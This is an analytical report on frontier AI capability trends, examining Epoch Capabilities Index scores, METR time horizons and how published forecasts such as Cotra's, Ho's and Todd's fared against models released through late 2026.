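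This gives a simple check on real data that works whatever the spread of the scores. A September 2026 table of ECI scores from Epoch AI has about 60 models up to Claude 3 Opus, released in February 2024, and more than 150 later ones. Without any trend, the later models should have set one or two record highs. They set 16, so luck can't explain the overall rise.

Luck can still decide individual records. In an Epoch AI table from earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead of Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. In the September table, Fable 5 was ahead by 162.5 to 161.7. Old scores can change because Epoch AI recalculates all scores together when new results arrive.

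A chart of records also leaves out the releases that fell short, which are the ones most likely to show a slowdown. Following a developer's flagship, its main model, from one release to the next is better because it includes releases that scored lower than their predecessors. GPT-4's June 2023 version scored 121.9, against 126.2 for the March version. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 144.6 to 143.0 in May 2025, and xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta scored 149.2, after 152.1 for Grok 4.20. The margins of error overlap in all three cases, so the newer models may not have been worse, but none of them would appear on a chart of records.

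### Drift, random walk and plateau

The change in score from one flagship to the next is a step. Three patterns differ in how their steps behave:

- In a drift, the average step is positive. Some steps can still be negative.
- In a random walk, the average step is zero, but each step starts from wherever the last one ended. With steps of typically 2 points, a score will typically be about 10 points from its starting level after 25 generations, in either direction.
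- In a plateau, scores vary around a fixed level, so a step up tends to be followed by a step down.

A random walk is the easiest pattern to mistake for a trend, because chance alone can carry it far from where it started. Its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, while a steady drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the two are easier to tell apart in a longer series.

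OpenAI's main models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol provide five steps:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.00 | Fixed | – |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.63 | 148.6–150.8 | −0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.31 | 151.7–155.1 | +3.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.49 | 154.6–158.4 | +3.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.67 | 156.4–161.5 | +2.18 |
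| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.06 | 158.7–164.4 | +2.39 |

The mean step is 2.2 points and the standard deviation is 1.6, so the standard error of the mean is 1.6/√5, or 0.7. A random walk would produce a mean this many standard errors from zero only about 3% of the time. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that conversion, an average step corresponds to a horizon about a third longer.

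Most neighbouring models have overlapping intervals, so the scores alone are not enough to show, for example, that GPT-5.6 Sol is better than GPT-5.5. The overlap matters less for the trend, because the mean step is the total rise divided by five and errors in the middle scores cancel out. Even the bottom of GPT-5.6 Sol's interval is almost 9 points above GPT-5's fixed score.

Five steps is a small sample, but scores also rose across other releases. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on a later version of the index, against 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding that step raises the mean to 2.5 points. Anthropic's Opus models improved at each of the six steps from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 5, by a mean of 3.1 points with a standard error of 0.8.

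Developers tend to release only models that beat the previous one, so the published score gains are not a random sample of the changes between a candidate and its predecessor. Suppose a developer's candidates are as likely to score below the current flagship as above it, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If the developer releases only the better ones, the published gains will average about 1.3 points.

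That gain may be real, but some of it may be the winner's curse, which should disappear on tests the developer didn't use to choose the release. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running its own evaluations and using independent leaderboards, but it also uses scores that developers report.

Selective release can also hide a plateau. If a company's candidate models keep failing to beat its flagship, it will release none of them, so the plateau will appear as a long gap between releases instead of a run of flat scores. The GPT-5 series shows no sign of this. The gaps between its releases ranged from 28 to 98 days, and the last was shorter than the first.

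### The year after GPT-4

The frontier has nearly stalled once since 2023. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus took the lead almost a year later with 126.5. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The median lead since Claude 3 Opus was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

With hindsight, the standstill fits a slow, steady rise, though anyone looking at the chart in February 2024 could reasonably have suspected a plateau. Epoch AI's trend line for the non-reasoning models of 2023 to early 2025 rises 6 points a year. GPT-4 was about 3 points above that line and Claude 3 Opus about 3 points below it, both well inside the line's 90% prediction interval. A new record-holder with GPT-4's score would not have fallen below that interval until July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4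 came out.

Models behind the frontier also kept improving. The best open model in the table went from 109.7 in February 2023 (LLaMA-65B) to 118.0 in December (Mixtral 8x7B). If AI methods had reached a general limit, these models probably would not have gained 8 points in the same period. More likely, GPT-4 was unusually far ahead of its time and rivals needed a year to catch up.

Leads have become much shorter since then, but this is poor evidence of faster progress. If several companies have models of similar strength, the lead can change often even when each company improves slowly. GPT-6 Astra took the lead in September 2026, and by November Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

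### The change of pace in 2024

The slope of the trend is better evidence. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The trend line for reasoning models also starts about 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models, which equals about nine months of progress at the old pace.

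A one-time jump is easy to confuse with a lasting change of pace when the data series is short. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's data, describes the 80% time horizon as stagnating after GPT-4, rising rapidly as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and returning to its earlier slope after o3. On that reading, most of the acceleration was temporary.

The ECI doesn't show the same return to the old pace. From o3 in April 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record score rose by 15.4 points in just under 14 months, or about 13 points a year. That is slower than the 18 points a year gained between o1-mini and o3, but still more than twice the old pace.

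The date of the change is uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. That analysis used data back to December 2021, and Epoch AI warned that scores from before 2023 were highly uncertain. If the April date is right, something other than reasoning models must have started the acceleration. But because so few models set records in 2024, an error of five months would not be surprising.

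The size of the change also depends on where researchers place the break. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, based partly on private tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described "a striking leap in scores" on many benchmarks. According to *Overview*, a set of notes on that document, Anthropic's index showed progress speeding up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint.

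One unusual model accounts for much of that range. Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line through the company's earlier frontier models, while Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was only 1.0 point above it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may have had more computing power than the trend would predict, in which case later models could fall back towards the line. It also raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the score.

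Whether a model looks like the start of an acceleration can depend as much on the choice of measure as on the choice of date. Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend for the 50% horizon, though well within the margin of error, and on or just below the trend for the 80% horizon.

### Eight curves and four measures

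In April 2026 Epoch AI published a more systematic test using four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code that learns to classify data.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, and another used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The third was a line that could bend once, at whichever date best fitted the data. The other five steepened smoothly, and ranged from an almost straight curve to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

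A flexible curve will nearly always match past data better than a straight line, even when the extra bends only follow noise. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted scores they had not been fitted to:

1. Fit each curve to the early models only. For the ECI, these were the models up to June 2024.
2. Use the curve to predict the scores of later models, and record the errors for those within six months.
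3. Add the next model to the early group, fit the curves again, and repeat until the data run out.
4. Compare the average errors of the eight curves.

Epoch AI then left out one model at a time, or a block of days, to see whether the winning curve changed. It also repeated the analysis with mainline numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead of record-setting models. In another version, it drew a straight line between each record and the next, so that frequent releases alone would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same each time.

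Three of the four measures, all except WeirdML, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the pair of separate lines predicted best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several steepening curves also predicted well on individual measures, so the data support a faster pace but do not show whether it is now constant or still increasing.

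The test imperfectly simulates forecasting because Epoch AI chose its eight curves after it knew that reasoning models had done well. In June 2024, nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models, because none had come out. This hindsight gives the pair of lines an advantage, but it doesn't undermine the finding that a single straight line did worse.

On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions, so models kept improving at the same pace. Epoch AI offers two possible reasons for the difference. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such limits. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace harder to detect.

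If the first reason is correct, part of the acceleration is limited to certain fields. The three measures that sped up lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. The ECI also includes mathematics and coding benchmarks, so the three measures overlap and are not fully independent evidence. Progress may have sped up much less in fields where answers are hard to check.

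But WeirdML is also a coding benchmark with automatic scoring, so the subject matter can't be the whole explanation. Its limits on attempts and tools may matter more. Running old and new models on WeirdML with tools and many more attempts would test this. If the acceleration then appeared, newer models would have improved mainly at long, interactive work.

### Whether newer models only compute longer

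Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, so newer models might score higher simply because they use more computing power on each question. Epoch AI acknowledges that several changes came at about the same time as the faster pace of improvement, including more computing per question and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Its trend lines can't separate the effects of these changes.

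McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three generations of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of GPT (5, 5.2 and 5.4) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute. Every model got the same scaffold and the same token limits, which ranged from 5 million to 30 million per attempt, far above the usual limits on most of the benchmarks. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The researchers also used existing results for ten models on a set of hacking challenges.

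They divided progress from one model generation to the next into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts, which excludes most lucky successes. Efficiency is the number of tokens a model writes to solve a task within its reach, and reliability is how often it succeeds on those tasks.

| Benchmark | Newer models solve more tasks | Newer models use fewer tokens per solved task | Newer models succeed more reliably |
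|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SWE-bench Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FrontierMath | Yes | No clear change | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Yes | No clear change | Yes |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | Yes | Yes | No clear change |

Newer models solved more tasks under the same limit on all six benchmarks, which should not have happened if they only computed longer. The increase was smallest on SWE-bench Pro. On four of the six, newer models also needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve, and this held when McFadyen and colleagues looked only at tasks that every model could solve.

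Extra computing still raised scores on some benchmarks. Raising the limit from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 points on average on FrontierMath, and scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by a similar amount. On the two software benchmarks and HealthBench, going beyond the usual limits added about 1 point or less. The two oldest models' scores on FrontierMath levelled off earlier than those of most newer models, so more tokens would probably not have let them catch up. Newer models had become better at using extra tokens, a real gain in ability that a test with a low limit could miss.

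A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and on most benchmarks one correct answer counted as a success. In half of the attempts on the five main benchmarks, the model also received feedback on whether each answer was right. Repeated guessing could therefore explain some successes, especially on questions with short answers. The FrontierMath results also come from only 12 problems.

A more important limitation is that all six models in the main experiment came out after reasoning models had become common. The study is good evidence that later progress didn't come only from models computing for longer, but it doesn't cover the jump of about 5 points in 2024. Longer computation could explain much of that jump, because the first reasoning models computed for longer than their predecessors.

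Equal token limits don't guarantee equal computation either, because a larger model does more calculation for each token. This also affects tests in which models have to answer without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports one such test on 37 sets of tasks. GPT-6 Astra got at least 98% right on ten of the sets, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. The newer model couldn't have gained this advantage by writing more, but it might be larger and so have done more calculation per token.

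Commercial releases vary in how many tokens they use. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol despite scoring higher. But Astra cost about 60% more to run at its highest setting because each token was more expensive. The higher price per token might reflect more computation or a higher profit margin.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 used almost four times the median number of output tokens for competing models and took an average of 45 minutes per task. Some of the gain from Fable 5 to 5.1 may therefore come from more computing, and measuring how much would require testing both models with the same computing budget.

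## How forecasts of capability trends have fared against later models

A curve that fits past scores well can still fail on the next models. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves tested this only in part, because Epoch AI chose the curves after seeing the scores. A fairer test has four requirements:

- The forecaster publishes the forecast before the models come out.
- The measure stays fixed. If the tasks, the marking or the test setup change in the meantime, nobody can tell how much of the error belongs to the forecast.
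- The forecast states its uncertainty. A forecaster who gives many ranges, each with a 60% chance of containing the result, should turn out right about 60% of the time.
- A simple rule takes the same test. Scores nearly always rise, so predicting a rise takes no skill. A good forecast should beat a plain extension of the recent trend.

Errors also need a sensible unit. Time horizons grow by multiplication, so it is easier to compare errors in doublings than in hours:

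error in doublings = log₂(forecast / result)

If the result is 40 hours, a forecast of 10 hours is two doublings too low. With horizons doubling every four months, the models would have reached 10 hours eight months earlier than forecast.

### Time horizons since March 2025

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon. They found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace, about four months, in 2024. The best model at the time had a horizon of about one hour. That gives two forecasts for a date m months after March 2025, where d is the doubling time in months:

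forecast = 1 hour × 2^(m/d)

A doubling time of seven months gives a horizon of about 7 hours for November 2026, 20 months later, and a doubling time of four months gives 32 hours. Kinniment and colleagues reported that month that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours. The seven-month forecast was therefore 1.9 doublings too low, and the four-month forecast was 0.2 doublings too high.

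However, the one hour and the 27 hours come from different tasks. METR rates every task by how long it takes people, which should make horizons comparable across suites, but tasks that take people equally long can be easier or harder for AI. When METR (2026) enlarged its first suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, or 0.6 doublings, although the model hadn't changed. If the new tasks of November 2026 shifted the horizon by as much in either direction, the figure comparable with the one hour would be between 17 and 42 hours. The slow forecast would still be much too low, and the fast one would still be close.

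The real effect may be larger. On METR's previous suite, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Going from 12 hours to 27 in nine and a half months would mean a doubling time of about eight months, but Kinniment and colleagues estimated 3.6 months. At their pace, a 27-hour horizon in November implies one of about 4 hours in February. So the new tasks may produce horizons little more than a third as long as the old ones would. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is too uncertain to settle this, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

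Human completion times are also less certain for longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR estimates that the added tasks would take people far longer than the original ones. Even if an error in those times had made the 27 hours 2.3 times too long, as ErnestScribbler found for the older suites, the true value would be about 12 hours, still well above 7.

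Measurements from before the change of tasks give a cleaner test. The table compares them with both forecasts.

| Date | Model | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling | Measured horizon | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.3 hours | First suite |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 hours | 4.0 hours | About 5 hours | First suite |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.0 hours | 6.7 hours | About 12 hours | Version 1.1 |
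| November 2026 | Best public models | 7.2 hours | 32 hours | Up to 27 hours | New, harder tasks |

By November 2025, the measured horizon was already more than twice the seven-month forecast. METR had not yet changed its tasks, so new tasks can't explain the gap. One model's horizon could be too high by luck, but the measured values are above that forecast in all four rows.

A forecaster in early 2025 had some reason to expect a slowdown. Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, and by March 2025 models had passed that range. Each further doubling of task length therefore required more improvement than the recent ones had, but the doublings came faster.

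A model's measured time horizon can change even when the tasks stay the same. In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its calculations that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones. The fix cut some recent horizons by up to 20%, or 0.3 doublings, which is more than the error of the four-month forecast. A forecast of time horizons therefore needs to specify the version of the method as well as the tasks.

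### Forecasts that were too fast

In the summer of 2025, the bold forecasts looked wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) described having seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 reached 2.3 hours, 1.8 doublings short of that. ryan_greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025 to that point, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, but not much.

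In August 2025, commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) checked another forecast, *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems soon take over AI research. One pointed out that its curve reached an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. Another noted that the scenario needed a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August, and that the record was about 75%.

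Both predictions did overestimate the pace of progress. Even Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of little more than an hour. But the commenter who discussed time horizons also expected GPT-5 to be the biggest release of the year, and three months later Claude Opus 4.5 had more than double GPT-5's 50% horizon. The eight-hour horizon that had seemed too bold a forecast in August came about six months late, if the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is right.

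### Cotra's two forecasts for the end of 2026

Cotra, a researcher at METR, made one of the better-documented forecasts, predicting the longest measured time horizon at the end of 2026. On 14 January 2026, the longest was Claude Opus 4.5's, at about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and continuing that trend would give somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, because the recent pace might have been faster. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

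This forecast meets three of the requirements because it has a date, a stated range and a simple extrapolation to compare it with. Its weakness is that the measure changed during the year.

Less than two months later, Cotra decided the forecast was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after its predecessor, and its estimated horizon was more than twice as long. Ten months of progress remained, so she no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess for the horizon was over 100 hours.

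If her January forecast followed a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on the logarithm of the horizon), it gave only about a 1% chance of a horizon of more than 100 hours. By March she thought a horizon that long was more likely than not.

The January forecast fits the results on the new tasks best. The 27-hour horizon reported on 20 November is just above her median, and closer to it than to the simple extrapolation of just under 20 hours. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the best models would reach about 35 hours by the end of December, within her range of 15 to 40. The March guess would then be at least 1.5 doublings too high on these tasks.

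But Cotra was forecasting results on the kind of tasks in METR's suite at the time, and the March guess may have been right for those tasks. Starting from 12 hours in early February, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 96 hours by the end of December. Applying the same doubling time to the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a range from about 40 to more than 500 hours, so the calculation shows only that 100 hours was a reasonable guess.

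METR warns that the old suite doesn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it can't settle the question. Models with true horizons of 24 and 100 hours would both solve nearly everything in it. In March, Cotra already doubted that her colleagues could build enough similar new tasks to measure horizons through the end of the year.

She also questioned whether very long horizons mean much. A one-hour job, such as finding one fault in a program, is hard to divide among several people because every step depends on the one before. A job of several months usually divides into shorter pieces. Under METR's rules, solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems already counts as a one-hour task, but large software projects are harder to classify. An agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep a much larger project going by planning it, dividing it up and keeping good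 records, so a small improvement could raise its measured horizon from weeks to years.

Cotra thought this probably wouldn't work completely, because people on large projects benefit from understanding the whole. But if it works for many projects, a forecast in hours will come to depend heavily on which tasks the testers include. She said agents already seemed to have horizons above 100 hours in March on extremely well-specified jobs, such as rebuilding an existing game in another form.

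These forecasts also do not cover tasks without checkable answers. According to Newsroom America, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations as part of its November update, and its staff found none of them useful.

### The forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues made a longer forecast on a broader measure, the ECI. In late 2025 they extended their trend of 0.55 capability units a year by three years, to about 4.4 units in October 2028. They gave the rise as 1.65 units in one place and 1.8 in another, but this difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the trend, which they put at 0.45 to 0.67 units a year.

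Two models that appear on both scales convert these units into points on the public index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81 units and 130 points, and GPT-5 has 2.65 units and 150 points:

points per unit = (150 − 130)/(2.65 − 1.81) ≈ 24

A rise of 1.8 units is therefore about 43 points (14 a year), and a rise of 1.65 units is about 39 points (13 a year). The forecast of 4.4 units for October 2028 corresponds to an ECI of about 192. The conversion is approximate because Epoch AI has added models and benchmarks since then.

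Epoch AI fitted its later line, which rises by 14 points a year, to data it had collected by 1 September 2026. The most recent model to set a record in that data was Claude Fable 5, from June. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out afterwards, so both can be used to test the line. The table also includes two simple rules for comparison.

| Forecast | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
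|---|---|---|
| No progress after Claude Fable 5 | 162 | 162 |
| Trend of non-reasoning models, 6 points a year | 145 | 147 |
| Ho and colleagues, converted | 165 | 167 |
| Epoch AI's line for reasoning models | 166 | 168 |
| Reported score | 166 | 174 |

Both forecasts were almost exactly right in September and clearly too low in November. Hong confirms that GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the two models at the top of the index, but Epoch AI has not confirmed its reported score of 174. If that score is right, the model is nearly 6 points above the line, or about five months of progress at the line's pace.

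A single model so far above the line doesn't prove a new trend. Its score of 174 is just inside Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for 19 November, which runs from 164.7 to 174.4. About one of the 6 points may also come from Epoch AI's recalculation of the index, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 161.1 to 162.

The result of 174 is harder to reconcile with the three-year forecast, whose uncertainty covers only the slope of the trend. Even the steepest slope in its range gives about 170 for November 2026. By then, the frontier score had risen by more than half the predicted amount in little more than a third of the time. If the 174 holds up, progress would have to slow to between 9 and 10 points a year for the score to be 192 in October 2028, as forecast.

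Still, both forecasts were much more accurate than the simple rules. In November, assuming no progress gave a forecast 12 points too low, twice the error of Epoch AI's line. Extending the old trend for non-reasoning models gave a forecast 27 points too low, because the pace of progress had changed.

Ho and colleagues had tested that weakness on past data. A forecast made in September 2024, just as the first reasoning models came out, would have slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year, which they attribute to the rapid spread of those models. The error grows with time. They estimated that capabilities improved by 0.35 units a year before the break and 0.69 after it, so a forecast based on the old pace falls behind by another 8 points every year.

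### Forecasts of single benchmarks

Forecasting one benchmark is harder in some ways, because its score can't pass 100% and faulty tasks may keep it well below that. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods. Some predicted the benchmark score directly from a model's release date or training computation. Others first predicted a general measure of the model's strength, then used that to predict the score. After trying the methods on 38 models with known results, the researchers chose one that uses the release date to predict a rating based on human votes, then uses that rating to predict the benchmark score.

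In February 2025, "Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and agents with a simple, general-purpose scaffold would score 54%. The paper warned that both figures might be too low, because its method did not account for models that compute for longer on each question.

The best published score by then was 80.9%, so the higher forecast was 6 points too high. The lower forecast was probably too low. In 2025, the Huxley-Gödel Machine began its long run from an agent that already scored 53.2% before any selection.

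A simple extrapolation would not have predicted the best agents' scores more accurately. The highest score was 33.2% in August 2024 and about 64% in April 2025. By January 2026, a straight line through those two points reaches 100%, and an S-shaped curve, which flattens near 100%, reaches 89%.

All of these forecasts were too high at least partly because of flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's audit implied that a perfect programmer who had never seen the tasks would score only about 84%. The forecasts of 87% by Pimpale and colleagues and 85% in *AI 2027* were both above that limit, although neither group could have known this. Later models did pass 85%, probably with some help from memorised details. A forecast can therefore miss because the benchmark is faulty and later come true because of contamination.

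Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was instead too low. He predicted that the best model would score 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September, as he reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

Corrections to FrontierMath during 2026 make it uncertain how far Todd's prediction was too low, because he made it for the benchmark as it then stood. When the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked as failing, so fixing the key can raise scores without any progress in capability. But the corrections can't explain the whole gap. Even if a third of the problems had been faulty and Epoch AI repaired them all, the repairs could have added at most about 33 percentage points. A model that scores 94% now would then have scored at least 61% or so before, nearly twice the prediction.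 If Epoch AI removed the faulty problems instead, that minimum would be about 63%.

The error of 62 percentage points also makes the models look further ahead of Todd's expectations than they were. Scores change fastest in the middle of a benchmark's range, so a moderate error in capability can produce a huge error in the score. Under the ECI formula, going from 32% to 94% takes 3.5 units of capability on a benchmark with a slope of 1, but only 0.7 on one with a slope of 5. At 0.55 units a year, 0.7 units is about 15 months of progress. A real estimate would require FrontierMath's own slope, but the example shows why such errors are better expressed in time than in points.

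Todd mainly scored other people's AI forecasts over 18 months, and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, did worst along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

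This is weaker evidence about forecasting skill than the number of questions suggests. All the forecasts covered the same 18 months, so one unexpected acceleration would make nearly all of them too low. It is also unclear how much of the company leaders' better record is due to judgement. They knew about unreleased models, and they have a commercial reason to predict fast progress whether or not it comes.

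### Why forecasters miss changes of pace

Nearly all of these forecasters got the direction right, which was easier than getting the pace right. Whether they overestimated or underestimated the pace depended on when their forecasts came due. In August 2025, the boldest forecasts looked too optimistic. By November 2026, the cautious ones looked worse, and most forecasts for that year that extended a long-run average had proved too low.

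Long-run averages fail in this way when the pace changes, because they mix slow early years with fast recent ones. Using only recent data, as the four-month doubling time estimate did, helps but raises the risk of mistaking a short burst for a permanent change. When Kwa and colleagues published that estimate, it was based on few models, so a forecaster could reasonably have ignored it.

Statistical tests can't remove this problem either. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress and found that their method could detect it within two to three months if scores were moderately noisy. But in simulations with no change of pace, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. It would also have missed the real acceleration of 2024, which they estimated at a factor of 1.95, just below their threshold of 2.

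The pace may have changed again in October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic had since advanced about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. Epoch AI's public scores partly support this. Anthropic's best models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about 22 points a year from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5. However, some of the later gain was catching up, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind GPT-5, while Claude Fable 5 took the overall lead.

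### Why a correct forecast doesn't identify the cause

Every trend line in these tests uses only the date as input, so it ignores how many model variants a developer tried, how it chose between them and how much computing power it used. If the ECI rises by 14 points a year, the line will predict the next score equally well whether the rise comes from selection on benchmarks, larger training runs or steadily growing contamination.

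A forecast supports one explanation of a trend only if the rival explanations predict something different. The forecasts made so far don't show whether benchmark selection or computing power drives the trend, because developers selected on benchmarks and increased computing power throughout the period. The two explanations would predict different results if developers stopped increasing their computing power but went on choosing models by benchmark scores. Scores should then keep rising at nearly the same pace if selection drives the trend, but rise more slowly if computing power does.

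Ho and colleagues did try to separate computing power from everything else, with the formula

capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

Here k is the gain from more computation, and b is the quality of the training method. Across three families of Llama models, each with members of different sizes built by the same method, k averaged 0.168, so ten times as much computation adds about 0.39 units. The estimated value of b rose by about 0.3 units a year at the frontier.

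On those figures, better methods account for a little over half of the yearly rise of 0.55 units, and more computation for the rest. Selection on benchmarks could have helped produce the better methods, but so could better data, theory or ideas that researchers would have adopted without any benchmark. The direct contribution of selection is therefore probably smaller than 0.3 units a year. This estimate is very rough, since each family has only four models. Ho and colleagues put the yearly gain from better methods at about 0.1 to 0.5 units, so selection could matter a great deal or hardly at all.

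The possible acceleration since October 2025 is ambiguous in the same way. Mowshowitz reports that METR thinks AI systems' help with research probably caused most of it. Stricter selection would be a different cause, but the two are hard to separate in practice. Research agents let a company try and score many more variants, so part of their contribution may come through selection on benchmarks.

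Outsiders can't examine the evidence closely enough to tell how forecasts of capability trends have fared against later models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the material that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. METR says that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine them.

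## Whether benchmark trends appear in real work

Even an accurate forecast of benchmark results can mislead an employer about what AI will be able to do. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that benchmark tasks are usually well defined, self-contained and easy to check, unlike much of what people do at work.

Some critics argue that models do worse in real work than their scores suggest. Others argue that models also improve more slowly there, and only this second claim casts doubt on whether the trend carries over to real work. Suppose the benchmark time horizon doubles every four months and the real-work horizon does the same, but 20 months behind. The benchmark horizon will always be 32 times as long, but models will match today's benchmark horizon in real work 20 months from now. If the real-work horizon doubles only every eight months, the ratio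 between the two horizons also doubles every eight months, and the delay keeps growing.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

Naam (2026) makes both claims in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares 80% time horizons on benchmarks with those in real work. He gets the benchmark horizons by converting models' ECI scores into METR's time horizons. He takes the real-work figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which cover work inside the two companies.

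The benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's real-work horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. With the *AI 2027* curve instead of the ECI, the ratios are 111 and 114. For the best models of 1 September, the ECI conversion gives a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real-work horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening.

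He lists three objections to the comparison. One is that the ECI may be the wrong measure, which matters a great deal for the September figures. Naam's 26.7 hours at 80% success is about as long as the 27 hours that METR measured in November at only 50%, so the conversion probably overstates what METR would have found. The ratio of 33 is less affected, because it implies a benchmark horizon of only about 6.6 hours.

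Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Such a lead could affect the September figures, which use the best models from any developer, but it can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare benchmark and real-work results for the same models.

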